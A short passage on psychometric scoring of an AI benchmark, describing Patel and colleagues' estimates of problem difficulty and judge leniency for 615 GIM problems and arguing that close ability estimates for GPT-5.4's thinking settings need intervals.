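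Patel and colleagues published their estimates of the difficulty and discrimination of the 615 public GIM problems and the leniency of the five judges. With these estimates, a researcher can score a new AI model using any one of the five judges and get an ability estimate within about 0.13 logits, on average, of the full panel's. Using a sixth judge would first require measuring its leniency on the same problems.

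Every estimate, including each judge's skill and each question's difficulty, needs a standard error or an interval. Patel and colleagues estimated GPT-5.4's ability at its two highest thinking settings as 1.227 and 1.214, with intervals of about 0.05 on either side, so the data can't show which setting was better. Yet they say their model put the two in the correct order, after the highest setting had the lower average raw score because some of its answers failed to arrive.
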